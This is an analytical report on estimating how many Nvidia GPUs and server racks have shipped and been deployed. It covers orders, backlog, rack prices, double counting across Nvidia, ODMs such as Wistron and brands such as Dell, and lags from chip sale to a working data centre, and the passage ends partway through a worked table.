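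Shortages make orders an even less reliable guide to deployment. Jeff Clarke, Dell's vice chairman, said in November that demand exceeded supply by a growing margin and that he expected the gap to be larger in 2027 than in 2026. Orders can therefore keep rising while parts shortages limit shipments. Customers who fear a shortage may also order early or place similar orders with several suppliers, so the suppliers' combined backlog may overstate how many servers customers will eventually buy.

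Both companies try to avoid unreliable orders. Dell checks whether customers have access to capital, land and power. Weigand said Supermicro tries to get purchase orders that customers can't cancel, though only "as much as possible". A customer who can't cancel may still take delivery months late.

Prepayments are stronger evidence of commitment because customers who have paid in advance are less likely to cancel. Supermicro records prepayments as deferred revenue, meaning payments for products or services it hasn't yet provided. Supermicro (2026) reported $2.6 billion of deferred revenue at the end of June, up from $0.7 billion a year earlier. Deferred revenue rose by a further $3.1 billion in the September quarter, mostly because of prepayments. However, these customers' chips aren't in use yet.

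Revenue is closer to deployment than orders are, since it normally means the customer has received the servers. Dell says it can have a tested rack running within six hours of delivery, but only if the building, power and cooling are ready.

Factory capacity is also easy to mistake for shipments. In August, Supermicro said it was on track to be able to produce more than 6,000 racks a month, compared with Morgan Stanley's estimate of 8,300 Nvidia racks from all ODMs in April. At ODM prices, a single month's output of 6,000 GB300 racks would cost about $24 billion, more than Supermicro's sales in the entire September quarter. The capacity must therefore include many cheaper racks, far exceed what the company ships, or both.

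### Why brand prices need a different divisor

Morgan Stanley's rack prices exclude the gross profit that a brand such as Dell adds when it resells an ODM's racks. The price to divide by is therefore higher:

> brand price = ODM price ÷ (1 − brand's gross margin)

Supermicro's margins give a rough idea of the difference. Its 6.3% margin in the December 2025 quarter is probably the better guide to large AI orders, because AI made up over 90% of sales. Its 12.7% margin in the September 2026 quarter covers a larger share of ordinary servers. The table applies both margins to Dell's AI revenue of $22.0 billion, on the simplifying assumption that all of it came from GB300 racks.

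| Price used | Price per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODM price | $4.00 million | 5,500 | 396,000 |
| With a 6.3% gross margin | $4.26 million | 5,160 | 372,000 |
| With a 12.7% gross margin | $4.58 million | 4,810 | 346,000 |

Using the ODM price would overstate the GPU count by 7–15%. Dell's true margin on AI servers may be outside this range, so these figures are examples rather than estimates of its shipments.

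Supermicro builds many of its own servers, so its costs don't start from an ODM's selling price. It also sells packages for whole data centres, which can include storage, network switches, cooling equipment, software and maintenance. If its AI revenue includes these extras, dividing that revenue by the price of a rack overestimates the number of GPUs, even after allowing for Supermicro's margin.

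Analysts need a separate price for eight-GPU servers, and the mix of these servers and racks can change quickly. KGI estimated that eight-GPU servers dominated Supermicro's AI shipments in 2025, but by that November the company was starting production of GB300 racks for what Weigand called one of the largest clusters in the world. An analyst who kept using KGI's estimate of the servers' share could badly misjudge the following quarter's shipments.

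The product generation matters even more when converting a backlog into racks and GPUs. At a 6.3% margin, Dell's $132.3 billion backlog would pay for about 31,000 racks with 2.2 million GPUs if every order were for GB300 racks, but only about 15,900 racks with 1.1 million GPUs if every order were for VR200 racks. The lower figures are probably closer because much of the backlog will ship in 2027 or later, although Dell also sells other AI servers.

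### Buyers that the Taiwanese figures show poorly

The ODMs' monthly sales figures don't name customers, so when Dell buys a rack from an ODM, they don't show whether it will go to a bank, a university or a small cloud company. Dell's results at least show how much of this business exists. More than 7,500 customers are deploying its packaged AI systems, which it calls "AI Factories", though some may have only a few servers.

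Supermicro's results are particularly useful for tracking "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Weigand said the customers that had each spent more than $1 billion included neoclouds. Supermicro reports as an American company and assembles servers in its own factories in the United States, Taiwan, Malaysia and the Netherlands. Those servers don't appear as finished servers in the ODMs' monthly sales, even if the ODMs made some of the parts.

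The two companies' results may also reflect purchases by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. Liang wrote in June that Supermicro was helping to build another gigawatt-scale data centre for SpaceX and xAI within a year, and Dell shares the work. Ehsan considers them the most likely candidate for Supermicro's 44% customer, but Supermicro hasn't named it.

The size of the purchases is plausible for such a project. If the customer spent its $8.8 billion entirely on GB300 racks, it bought roughly 1,900–2,100 of them. At about 120 kilowatts each, they would draw around 240 megawatts. Several other AI companies are building on a similar scale, so the size of the purchases doesn't identify the customer.

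Large customers can also switch between brands and ODMs. On the August call, a Citi analyst said investors were worried about big data-centre customers buying directly from ODMs instead of from Supermicro. Liang replied that his company does both kinds of business. If a customer moved an order from Supermicro to Quanta, Supermicro's sales would fall and Quanta's would rise, but the same number of chips would go into data centres.

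## Double counting between boards, trays, racks and sellers

Dell competes with the ODMs for some customers but also buys from them. When Dell sells a rack that contains Wistron's compute trays, Dell, Wistron and Nvidia all report revenue from the same 72 GPUs. Each company's accounts are correct, but adding their revenues together to estimate how many chips the industry has shipped counts those GPUs more than once.

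### One rack in three companies' accounts

Suppose Wistron builds the trays for 1,000 GB300 racks, which hold 72,000 GPUs in total, and Dell assembles and sells the racks. Morgan Stanley (2026) estimated that an ODM would charge $4.0 million for such a rack. The table below starts from that price and assumes that the trays make up 90% of it, that Nvidia supplies all the GPUs, CPUs and networking chips, and that Dell earns a gross margin of 6.3%.

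| Company | What it sells | Revenue ($ billion) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and boards | 3.0 | 72,000 |
| Wistron | Trays | 3.6 | 72,000 |
| Dell | Finished racks | 4.3 | 72,000 |
| Naive total | | 10.9 | 216,000 |
| Corrected total | | 4.3 | 72,000 |

The corrected revenue is Dell's alone, because Dell's price includes what it paid Wistron, and Wistron's price includes what it paid Nvidia. Dividing the naive revenue by $4.0 million per rack doesn't remove the double counting, and gives about 2,700 racks with 196,000 GPUs.

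Board makers' output can also be double counted. For the GB200, Nvidia supplied tray makers with whole boards, including the GPUs, CPU and memory, as well as the switch trays and the copper backplane, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present*. Other companies make such boards for Nvidia, including Wistron, whose Fort Worth plant TrendForce describes as the first in the United States to mass-produce the GB300 board. The GPUs on the plant's boards will later appear in trays, perhaps Wistron's own, so adding its output to a count of trays or racks would count those GPUs twice.

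If Nvidia began selling finished VR200 trays, the chain would change again, and a single tray could appear in the figures of Nvidia, a rack assembler, a brand and the company that made the tray. TrendForce reported that when an analyst raised this possibility in November 2025, Wistron replied that it was still doing the work and expected no major impact.

The overlap between ODMs and brands can be useful for forecasting. TheFly's *Wistron has positive read to Dell AI server momentum, says Morgan Stanley* reports that the bank's analysts raised their forecast for Wistron's GB200 racks and took this as good news for Dell's AI orders, backlog and revenue, because Wistron was Dell's major partner for the product. The inference is sound because Wistron's sales come earlier in the chain, but if Dell's sales rise after Wistron's, both increases may well come from the same racks.

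The overlap between Wistron's revenue and server brands' revenue has to be checked order by order. *Wistron sees AI server growth accelerate in August* (Lee, 2026) reports that Wistron also had new orders from HPE, Lenovo and Oracle in August 2026. HPE and Lenovo resell servers, so their orders will appear in their own revenue as well as Wistron's. Oracle would probably use the servers in its own cloud, in which case no brand would report revenue from them.

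### Wistron's trays in Morgan Stanley's rack count

Double counting can also affect figures given in racks. Kao and colleagues estimated April 2026 output at 8,300 racks but warned that deliveries to end customers were probably lower, because their rack equivalents for Wistron do not allow for the time needed to assemble and test the racks.

Leaving out Wistron's 1,300–1,400 rack equivalents reduces the total to about 6,950. That underestimates the number of finished racks, because other companies were presumably completing racks in April with trays Wistron had shipped earlier. If assembly and testing took exactly a month, those racks would contain the 1,500–1,600 rack equivalents of trays that Wistron shipped in March. The corrected total would then be about 8,500, slightly more than the published one.

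So the warning holds best while Wistron's shipments are growing, because it then ships more trays each month than assemblers build into racks from earlier shipments. It also holds for a running total since production began, because some trays are always waiting for assembly. It may not hold for a month like April, when Wistron's shipments fell.

This is a timing error. A true double count would occur if Wistron shipped trays to another company in the same series, which then assembled the racks. Kao and colleagues list Wiwynn and "Others" separately from Wistron, and Wiwynn (2026) reports developing its Nvidia systems with Wistron, so some of Wiwynn's racks could contain Wistron's trays. The analysts may already have removed any overlap. On their figures, the largest possible correction is 1,100–1,200 racks, which would lower the total to about 7,150. This assumes that they removed no overlap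 and that every rack from Wiwynn and the others contained Wistron's trays.

Rack equivalents are suitable for estimating how many GPUs have been built into trays, but less so for estimating how many complete machines customers have received. A tray holds four GPUs whether or not it is in a rack.

Forecasters don't always make clear which of these they are counting. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Nomura cut its 2026 forecast to 60,000 NVL72 racks, compared with Morgan Stanley's 70,000–80,000. Removing Wistron's 16% April share would lower the midpoint of Morgan Stanley's range to about 63,000, close to Nomura's figure. The similarity could be a coincidence, since Nomura made its forecast months later, after production constraints had delayed Rubin, and raised its 2027 forecast at the same time.

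### Parents and subsidiaries

Wistron and Foxconn each have a large subsidiary that publishes its own results. Wistron's is Wiwynn, and Foxconn's is Foxconn Industrial Internet, a Shanghai-listed maker of servers and network equipment. Each parent's consolidated revenue already includes its subsidiary's revenue.

The consolidation also covers subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Washinmura's *【Wistron】Subsidiary Wiwynn International Corporation (WYUS) Adds New Endorsement Guarantee Amount* (2026), a repost of a company filing, describes one of Wiwynn's units as a consolidated subsidiary of Wistron.

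The table shows how much the error matters for the third quarter of 2026. The figures for Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn come from 黃, and Foxconn's come from *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修* (黃, 2026). *A股9000亿市值巨头* (陈, 2026) gives Foxconn Industrial Internet's revenue as 383.6 billion yuan, converted here at NT$4.9 to the yuan.

| Company | Reported revenue (NT$ billion) | Amount to include (NT$ billion) |
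|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 3,016 | 3,016 |
| Foxconn Industrial Internet | About 1,880 | 0 |
| Wistron | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| Wiwynn | 435 | 0 |
| Quanta | 1,116 | 1,116 |
| Total | About 7,600 | 5,280 |

Adding all five gives a total that is 44% too high. Even the corrected total covers all products, not just AI servers.

To compare Wiwynn's custom-chip business with the rest of its parent, Wistron, an analyst might subtract Wiwynn's revenue from Wistron's consolidated revenue. This leaves NT$714 billion for the rest of the group, but that figure is correct only if Wiwynn and the other Wistron companies sold nothing to each other, because consolidated revenue excludes sales within the group and Wiwynn's own revenue includes them. If Wiwynn had sold NT$50 billion of equipment to other Wistron companies, it would have contributed only NT$385 billion to consolidated revenue, and the rest of the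 group would have contributed NT$764 billion.

Foxconn's cloud and networking category brought in about NT$1,630 billion, less than the roughly NT$1,880 billion at its subsidiary Foxconn Industrial Internet. The subsidiary must therefore sell products outside that category, sell to other companies in the Foxconn group, or both, so its revenue can't stand in for the parent's cloud and networking revenue.

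Growth rates can also be double-counted when a parent company and its subsidiary both report them. In November, Foxconn reported third-quarter growth of 70% in GPU servers and 150% in custom-chip servers. Its subsidiary Foxconn Industrial Internet had reported the same figures two weeks earlier. Foxconn was almost certainly describing its subsidiary's shipments, so its announcement did little to confirm the earlier one. The subsidiary's report is still valuable because it came first and also gave growth from the previous quarter, which was 15% for the GPU racks and 80% for the custom-chip servers.

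### How IDC separates ODMs from brands

The research firm IDC avoids most of this overlap by assigning each server to the company that sells it to the end customer. Its quarterly server tracker has a row for each leading brand and one, "ODM Direct", for servers that cloud companies and other customers buy directly from the manufacturer. A server that Quanta builds for Dell belongs in Dell's row, and one that Quanta sells to a cloud company belongs in ODM Direct.

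IDC's definition of an ODM Direct sale, given in *Worldwide 2019 Enterprise ODM Direct Infrastructure Market Value Surpasses $21B* (2020), excludes any sale that involves a brand or other intermediary. The ODM, or an integrator working with it, must do the final assembly and ship the system to the customer's site. The customer may do some installation work, but the basic system must arrive assembled. Wistron's sales of trays to Dell therefore don't count as ODM Direct sales.

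IDC first published the category separately in 2013, when cloud companies such as Amazon and Facebook were increasingly bypassing the brands, according to The Register's *Branded server vendors* (2013). It is now the largest row in the tracker. The latest figures, from Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (2026), cover servers of all kinds.

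| Seller | Second quarter of 2025 ($ billion) | Second quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODM Direct | 66.3 | 89.7 | +35% |
| Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, HPE and IEIT Systems | 26.1 | 50.7 | +94% |
| Rest of market | 16.9 | 26.0 | +53% |
| Total | 109.4 | 166.3 | +52% |

These rows can be added together, unlike the companies' own revenue figures. They also show that the five brands' sales almost doubled in a year, so anyone who adds brand revenue to ODM revenue may now have twice as much overlap to remove.

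ODM Direct excludes servers that ODMs build for brands, so it understates the ODMs' total server sales. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* that ODM Direct grew only 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, while its share of the market fell from 64.1% to 50.2%. Quanta's and Wistron's sales roughly doubled over the first ten months of the year. Servers built for brands probably explain part of this difference.

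Errors in IDC's estimates may explain some of the rest. IDC (2025) first put ODM Direct revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 at $36.6 billion. A year later, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) put it at $41.5 billion, 14% higher. The figures for Dell, Supermicro and the other named brands stayed the same, so almost all of the revision to the market total came from ODM Direct. Brands publish accounts that IDC can check, but sales from ODMs to cloud companies are harder to observe. The revision also lowers the growth rate for the following year from 82% to 60%.

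Morgan Stanley's rack count can be roughly checked against IDC's total for GPU servers. Kao and colleagues forecast about 10,000 racks from Foxconn in the second quarter of 2026, more than 7,000 from Quanta and about 4,200 rack equivalents from Wistron. At $4.0 million each, these roughly 21,200 racks would be worth about $85 billion. IDC put revenue from all GPU servers that quarter at $87.4 billion, which leaves almost nothing for eight-GPU servers or the brands' profit margins.

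Part of the problem may be Wistron's trays, which IDC wouldn't count until a brand or an ODM sold the finished system. Excluding them leaves 17,000 racks, which would be worth $68 billion, or 78% of IDC's figure. That is more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the trays are the cause. Some racks may have been cheaper GB200s, customers may have supplied some of the chips, and Kao and colleagues' figures were forecasts.

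IDC's unit counts are also ambiguous, because an NVL72 rack could count as one server or as 18. IDC gives an average price of nearly $170,200 for a GPU server, which implies about 514,000 of them in the quarter. If each rack counted as one server, the remaining revenue would average only around $5,300 for each of the other 490,000 or so servers, far too little for a GPU server. IDC therefore probably counts each compute tray as a server. Its 2024 list of server types had no rack-scale category, but IDC later added one.

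### Chips that the totals miss

Adding revenue from several stages makes a total too high, but the total can also miss chips, for example when customers consign parts. If customers supply the GPUs, CPUs and memory for 1,000 GB300 racks, the ODM books only about $0.9 billion for them. Dividing that revenue by the full price of $4.0 million per rack gives about 230 racks, so the estimate misses about 55,000 of the 72,000 GPUs.

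Counts based on IDC's categories can miss accelerators in another way. Stolarski and colleagues class a server as "non-accelerated" if the end user adds the accelerator, so the server is in the market total but not in a count of GPU servers. This probably matters little for NVL72 racks, whose GPUs are already on the boards when the trays are built, and more for ordinary servers that take plug-in cards.

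Other chips go through companies that publish no monthly sales in Taiwan. In 2019, seven Taiwanese manufacturers accounted for 89% of the ODM Direct market and other companies for 11%. In the second quarter of 2026, the Chinese brand IEIT Systems sold $4.0 billion of servers, and companies outside IDC's named categories sold another $26.0 billion. Not all of these servers had accelerators, and Taiwanese ODMs may have built some of them. Still, the amounts are too large for the three main ODMs to represent the whole industry.

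Unlisted companies are the hardest to cover because they may publish no sales figures. The Register noted in 2013 that large integrators often did the final assembly of the ODMs' systems. If an unlisted integrator buys its trays from Wistron, a count of trays already includes the GPUs in its racks, but the count misses those GPUs if the integrator buys boards from Nvidia and builds its own trays.

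The same question applies to smaller listed manufacturers such as ASUS. The Vera Rubin rack it showed in November holds the usual 72 GPUs, according to EconoTimes. Whether to add ASUS's racks to a tray count depends on who made the trays.

Omissions and double counting can cancel out. Suppose an analyst counts the same 1,000 racks at both Wistron and Dell but misses 1,000 racks from an unlisted assembler. The total of 2,000 is right by accident, and it will be wrong once shipments of one group of racks grow faster than the other. A total that matches another estimate is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has handled the overlaps correctly.

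### A procedure for removing the overlap

The remedy is to count each chip at a single point in the chain:

1. Choose one stage, such as compute trays, and one period.
2. List which companies supply which others, including sales between parents and subsidiaries.
3. Remove figures from other stages if they describe chips already in the count.
4. Add chips that bypass the companies in the count, such as those on consignment or in servers from other assemblers.

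Trays for Rubin racks are convenient to count because their assembly is concentrated at Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Finished racks are better for estimating how many machines are ready for delivery. The sale to the end customer is the natural point at which to measure spending on servers, as IDC's tracker does. A count of all Nvidia GPUs also has to include eight-GPU servers, which contain no NVL72 trays.

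This example uses invented figures for one month and counts trays in rack equivalents. Wistron supplies 300 rack equivalents to Wiwynn and 1,000 to Dell. Dell also buys 200 finished racks from Quanta, and Supermicro builds 400 racks with its own trays.

| Company | Reported racks or rack equivalents | Amount to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | 2,000 | 2,000 | Makes its own trays |
| Wistron | 1,300 | 1,300 | Makes its own trays |
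| Wiwynn | 300 | 0 | Uses Wistron's trays |
| Dell | 1,200 | 0 | Buys from Wistron and Quanta |
| Supermicro | 400 | 400 | Bypasses the three large tray makers |
| Total | 5,200 | 3,700 | |

Double counting adds 108,000 GPUs to the naive total, making it 41% too high. Leaving out Supermicro would instead cause an undercount of 28,800 GPUs.

The second step is the hardest in practice, because companies seldom publish how much they buy from each other. A range then reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected figure. If the analyst in this example didn't know where Dell's racks came from, the total could be anywhere from 3,700, if all of them contained trays already counted, to 4,900, if none did. Evidence about the source of those racks would improve the estimate more than a more precise figure for Quanta's output.

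## Time lags between chip, rack and working data centre

An analyst who counts each chip only once must still decide which month or quarter to count it in. A GPU can enter Nvidia's revenue in July, leave a factory inside a rack in September and start running in a data centre in November or later. A count based on Nvidia's sales therefore differs from a count of racks, even if both are correct, because some chips have been sold but have not yet shipped in racks.

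### How long each step takes

Companies seldom publish how long a step takes. Most of the known durations describe the launch of a new product, when work is slowest, or come from sellers that benefit from quoting a short time.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts the start of volume production of Vera Rubin parts in spring 2026 and the first sales of complete racks in August. A year earlier, DRAMeXchange, a memory-market site run by TrendForce, described a similar plan for the GB300, in which chips and compute trays would enter production by May 2025 and full racks would follow from the third quarter.

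Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that large cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they took with the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. The table adds figures from Supermicro and Dell.

| Step | Duration | Who books revenue, and when |
|---|---|---|
| From volume production of parts to the first racks | 3–5 months for Vera Rubin; 2–4 months planned for GB300 | Nvidia, when a buyer takes control of the chips or boards |
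| Holding parts, building and testing | 74 days at Supermicro | An ODM that sells trays, when the buyer takes control of them |
| Delivery | Days by air, weeks by sea | The ODM or brand that sells the rack, when the customer takes control of it |
| Installing one tested rack | Up to six hours, according to Dell | Usually nobody |
| Bringing a new product into production at a large cloud company | About one month for Vera Rubin, two for Grace Blackwell | The cloud company, as it rents out the chips |
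| Waiting for a building or power | No standard time | Nobody |

These durations can't simply be added together, because the first row already includes some building and testing, and the last wait may begin before the rack is built.

A server maker records revenue when control of a rack passes to the buyer. Depending on the contract, that may happen when the rack leaves the factory, when it arrives, or only after the customer has tested it, so two identical racks can enter revenue weeks apart. Accounting rules also allow "bill-and-hold" sales, in which the seller books the revenue while the rack is still in its warehouse. The customer must have a real reason for asking the seller to hold the rack, such as an unfinished building, and the seller must set the rack aside and have it ready to ship.

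Suppose Nvidia sold the boards for 1,000 racks on 20 July 2026, Wistron sold the finished trays in late August, and Dell delivered the racks in early November. Nvidia would report the resulting revenue on 26 August, Wistron by 10 September, and Dell around the end of February 2027. An analyst comparing the companies' latest results in December would find revenue from these racks, which hold 72,000 GPUs, in Nvidia's and Wistron's figures but not in Dell's.

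### The GB200 launch

Nvidia sent customers the first Blackwell GPU samples between May and July 2024, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%*. Nvidia had to change a mask, one of the patterns used to print the chip's circuits. It planned its first Blackwell sales for the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025.

On 18 November 2024 Michael Dell, Dell's chief executive, announced that his company was shipping the world's first GB200 NVL72 racks, to the neocloud CoreWeave. Foxconn and Quanta said their own deliveries were on schedule, according to TrendForce (2024). Foxconn planned small shipments that quarter, and both companies expected to increase production in the first quarter of 2025. The news site The Information had just reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in 72-GPU racks, and that this had led to design changes and delays.

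Less than three weeks after Dell's announcement, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment(4Q24 and 1Q25)* (2024) warned that GB200 shipments might slip to the second and third quarters of 2025. The main difficulties were high-speed connections between chips and cooling. TrendForce's *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024) repeated the forecast on 17 December. GPU production was mostly going to plan, so the delay was in building the GPUs into racks.

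Later estimates support TrendForce's view of when racks would ship in volume. About 1,000 shipped in the first quarter of 2025, followed by 1,500 in April and 2,500 in June. Foxconn and Quanta were technically right that production would increase in the first quarter, but it started from almost nothing. Dell's announcement was also accurate, but it was poor evidence of volume, since shipments didn't reach 1,500 racks a month until about five months later.

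Nvidia had already reported $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, far more than those racks could account for. If Nvidia's parts for one rack cost about $3.0 million, as in the GB300 example in the previous section, that revenue would correspond to about 3,700 racks. Only about 1,000 had shipped by the end of March, two months after the quarter closed.

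The difference of 2,700 racks, or about 194,000 GPUs, wasn't all unfinished stock, because Blackwell revenue also included GPUs for eight-GPU servers, which could reach customers sooner. If half of the $11.0 billion was for GB200 racks, it would cover about 1,800 racks, leaving parts for some 800 racks, or 60,000 GPUs, still in factories at the end of March. Nvidia's sales in February and March would have added to that stock.

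This stock builds up because Nvidia sells the boards before the hardest tests. A board can pass its own tests and be counted in Nvidia's revenue, then wait for months because the rack around it leaks or its connections fail. Once the manufacturer fixes the problem, it can finish racks using boards it bought months earlier. Rack shipments can then grow much faster than Nvidia's sales, as may have happened in spring 2025.

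### Where the waiting chips appear

No single company's accounts show all the chips between Nvidia and a working data centre.

| Where the chips are | Whose accounts include them | Has Nvidia booked the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| With Nvidia or its contractors | Nvidia's inventory | No |
| In an ODM's factory | The ODM's inventory, or the customer's accounts under consignment | Yes |
| In a brand's factory | Dell's or Supermicro's inventory | Yes |
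| At the customer's site, not yet in use | The customer's property and equipment, often as assets under construction | Yes |

Nvidia's inventory is therefore evidence of future sales, whereas the chips in the GB200 example were on other companies' books. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said inventory had risen to $32 billion as the company prepared to launch Vera Rubin. At that quarter's gross margin of 75%, this was about four months of Nvidia's cost of sales. The inventory includes memory and unfinished parts as well as GPUs.

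The increase looks less unusual given Nvidia's growth. A year earlier, inventory was $15 billion, up from $11 billion the quarter before, according to Alpha Spread. Inventory roughly doubled over the year, but so did revenue. A growing company needs more stock even if each chip stays in stock no longer than before.

Nvidia's "days of sales outstanding", another figure from the August call, rose to 60. It measures how long customers take to pay after Nvidia books a sale, not how long delivery takes. Kress attributed the rise to longer payment terms on some large purchases that would ship over several quarters. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over a longer period of eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Counting all of them on the day of the announcement would therefore overstate deployment for almost two years.

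### The change from GB300 to VR200

Nvidia announced in the first quarter of 2026 that Vera Rubin was in "full production", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin AI servers to ship to customers by August this year* (2026). The first racks for sale were still at least four months away. Mike Yang, an executive vice president at Quanta, expected customers to receive the first units by August and large cloud companies to have integrated them by the fourth quarter. Nvidia began production shipments in August, as Yang had expected.

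The ODMs' total revenue showed little sign of the gap between the two products. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reports that the older GB racks, custom-chip servers for Google and Amazon, and general-purpose servers supported sales in the meantime.

Nvidia's own sales of Vera Rubin started fast. Kress said in August that it would bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October. Tom's Hardware estimated this at $19.9 billion, assuming that data-centre sales would make up 92% of the $108 billion revenue forecast. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the actual figure at $20 billion. That was about 19% of data-centre revenue, because Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, more than its forecast implied.

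Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, so the number of racks has to be estimated. Dividing $20 billion by the full VR200 price would undercount them, because part of that price goes to other suppliers. In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, Nvidia's processors and networking chips cost about $4.9 million per rack, or $6.9 million if Nvidia also supplies the memory. At those prices, $20 billion covers Nvidia's parts for about 2,900–4,100 racks, with 210,000–296,000 GPUs. The true number of racks is lower if the revenue included eight-GPU servers or Vera CPUs sold separately.

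These are rack equivalents, and some were probably still boards or trays when Nvidia's quarter ended. Newsquawk's *Foxconn (2317 TT) to start shipping Nvidia (NVDA) Vera Rubin platforms* reports that Foxconn planned to start shipping in the fourth quarter. If it did, most of the chips Nvidia sold to it by 25 October can't have left its factories in finished racks by that date.

Nvidia's sales normally come before the assembler's, since Nvidia has to sell the chips before anyone can build them into a rack. Newsquawk says the assembler usually confirms volume production several quarters before the chip designer books revenue, which may be true of announcements.

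KGI forecast 5,000–10,000 VR200 racks for the fourth quarter of 2026. Whether that is achievable depends heavily on the time between Nvidia selling the chips and the rack being finished. If the lag is two months, racks finished by 31 December contain chips sold by 31 October, less than a week after the end of Nvidia's quarter. The $20 billion then covers nearly all the chips in those racks, and the total falls short of even 5,000 racks.

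A lag of one month gives a higher total. If Nvidia's Vera Rubin sales doubled to $40 billion in the following quarter, or about $13 billion a month, chips sold by the end of November would be enough for about 4,900–6,900 racks, which reaches the lower part of KGI's range. Getting to 10,000 racks would take much faster sales, a shorter lag or both.

Other forecasts are also closer to the bottom of that range. The broker KeyBanc cut its own estimate to 6,000 racks because of delays to HBM4, the memory inside the Rubin package, according to *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*. Lee and Li's report of supply constraints in November and Nomura's decision to move some deliveries into 2027 also suggest lower shipments. No public count of VR200 racks shipped since August has confirmed any of these figures.

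KeyBanc cut its forecast of GPU production by 25%, from 2 million to 1.5 million, but halved its forecast of racks. A delay can easily reduce the year's racks more than its GPUs, because racks come at the end of the chain. More of the year's planned rack shipments fall in the last few weeks, so a delay of a month or two pushes many of them into the next year.

In the revised figures, too, many GPUs are outside racks. The 6,000 racks hold 432,000 packages, which is 29% of the 1.5 million GPUs if KeyBanc counts each package as one GPU. If it counts each die, there are 750,000 packages and the racks hold 58% of them. The rest would be in eight-GPU servers or waiting for assembly.

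### After delivery

Dell's six-hour figure is compatible with the month or so that Kerravala reports for large cloud companies, because it covers a single rack and excludes the work of joining racks into a cluster. At six hours per rack, one team working around the clock would need 250 days to install 1,000 racks, and ten teams would need 25.

Early installations are poor evidence of how quickly later racks will be installed. According to Verdict, Vera Rubin racks were already operating in late August 2026 at partners including CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, though production shipments had begun only that month. These may have been early test units. Blackwood lists the same five companies in November, when each could have had anywhere from a handful of racks to hundreds.

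AlphaSense describes Supermicro's 74 days as inventory and production turnaround time, which had fallen from about 100 days over three quarters and which Supermicro hopes to reduce to 50. The figure covers Supermicro's own parts and factories. It is sometimes mistaken for the time from order to working servers, but it doesn't include the customer's wait before Supermicro has the parts, or the wait for power after delivery.

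The figure may be close to an ordinary financial ratio, days of inventory. In the September 2026 quarter, Supermicro's sales of $19.9 billion and gross margin of 12.7% imply costs of about $189 million a day. The $12.9 billion of inventory it held at the start of the quarter would last 68 days at that rate. Hess also links the shorter turnaround to faster cash conversion, meaning less time between paying for parts and receiving the customer's money.

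If so, the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that Supermicro builds servers faster. Part of the quarter's sales came from deployments it had scheduled for earlier periods. Shipping a finished rack that has been waiting for a customer reduces inventory and raises sales, so the ratio falls even if assembly and testing take as long as before.

A shortage of power can delay a rack for much longer than assembly does. TrendForce (2026) puts the VR200's consumption at about 225 kilowatts, compared with about 150 for the GB300. A hall with 15 megawatts for its racks can run 100 GB300 racks with 7,200 GPUs, but only 66 VR200 racks with 4,752. A customer that planned the hall for GB300 racks may therefore have to store some of the VR200 racks it receives, even if the hall opens on time.

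The 8,300 racks that Morgan Stanley estimated for April 2026 would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at 150 kilowatts each, before cooling. If their buyers had opened data centres with only 1 gigawatt of rack power that month, about 1,600 racks with 118,000 GPUs would have had to wait. For comparison, Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, an increase of roughly 0.4 gigawatts a month.

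The number of chips waiting for power is unknown. Kress said every cloud company Nvidia serves is fully using its Nvidia chips, which gives customers a strong reason to switch on new ones quickly. KGI's *IT Hardware* (2026) cites persistent capacity constraints among the reasons for heavy investment by American cloud companies. But a cloud company could be fully using its installed chips while others sit in storage, because it can't rent out a rack it hasn't connected.

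There is good evidence that buildings and power cause delays. Some of Supermicro's customers weren't ready for their servers in the June 2026 quarter, partly because of power shortages. Nvidia has begun to secure sites itself, announcing in August that it had obtained land, power and building capacity from SoftBank's energy business for a 4.25-gigawatt project that OpenAI will use. It would have little reason to do this if its customers could always find enough space with power in time.

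### Why a fixed lag fails during a product change

A simple way to allow for these delays is to assume that racks follow chip sales by a fixed number of months. This works while the product stays the same but can fail badly during a changeover, because the old and new products take different amounts of time to build.

The number of chips waiting between sale and rack follows from a simple equation:

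> chips waiting at the end = chips waiting at the start + chips sold − chips shipped in racks

In this invented example, Nvidia sells enough chips for 8,000 racks every month. Chips for the old product take one month to be built into racks, and chips for the new one take three. Nvidia moves its sales to the new product over four months. All figures are in racks or rack equivalents.

| Month | Chips sold, old | Chips sold, new | Racks shipped, old | Racks shipped, new | Total racks | Chips waiting at month's end |
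|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
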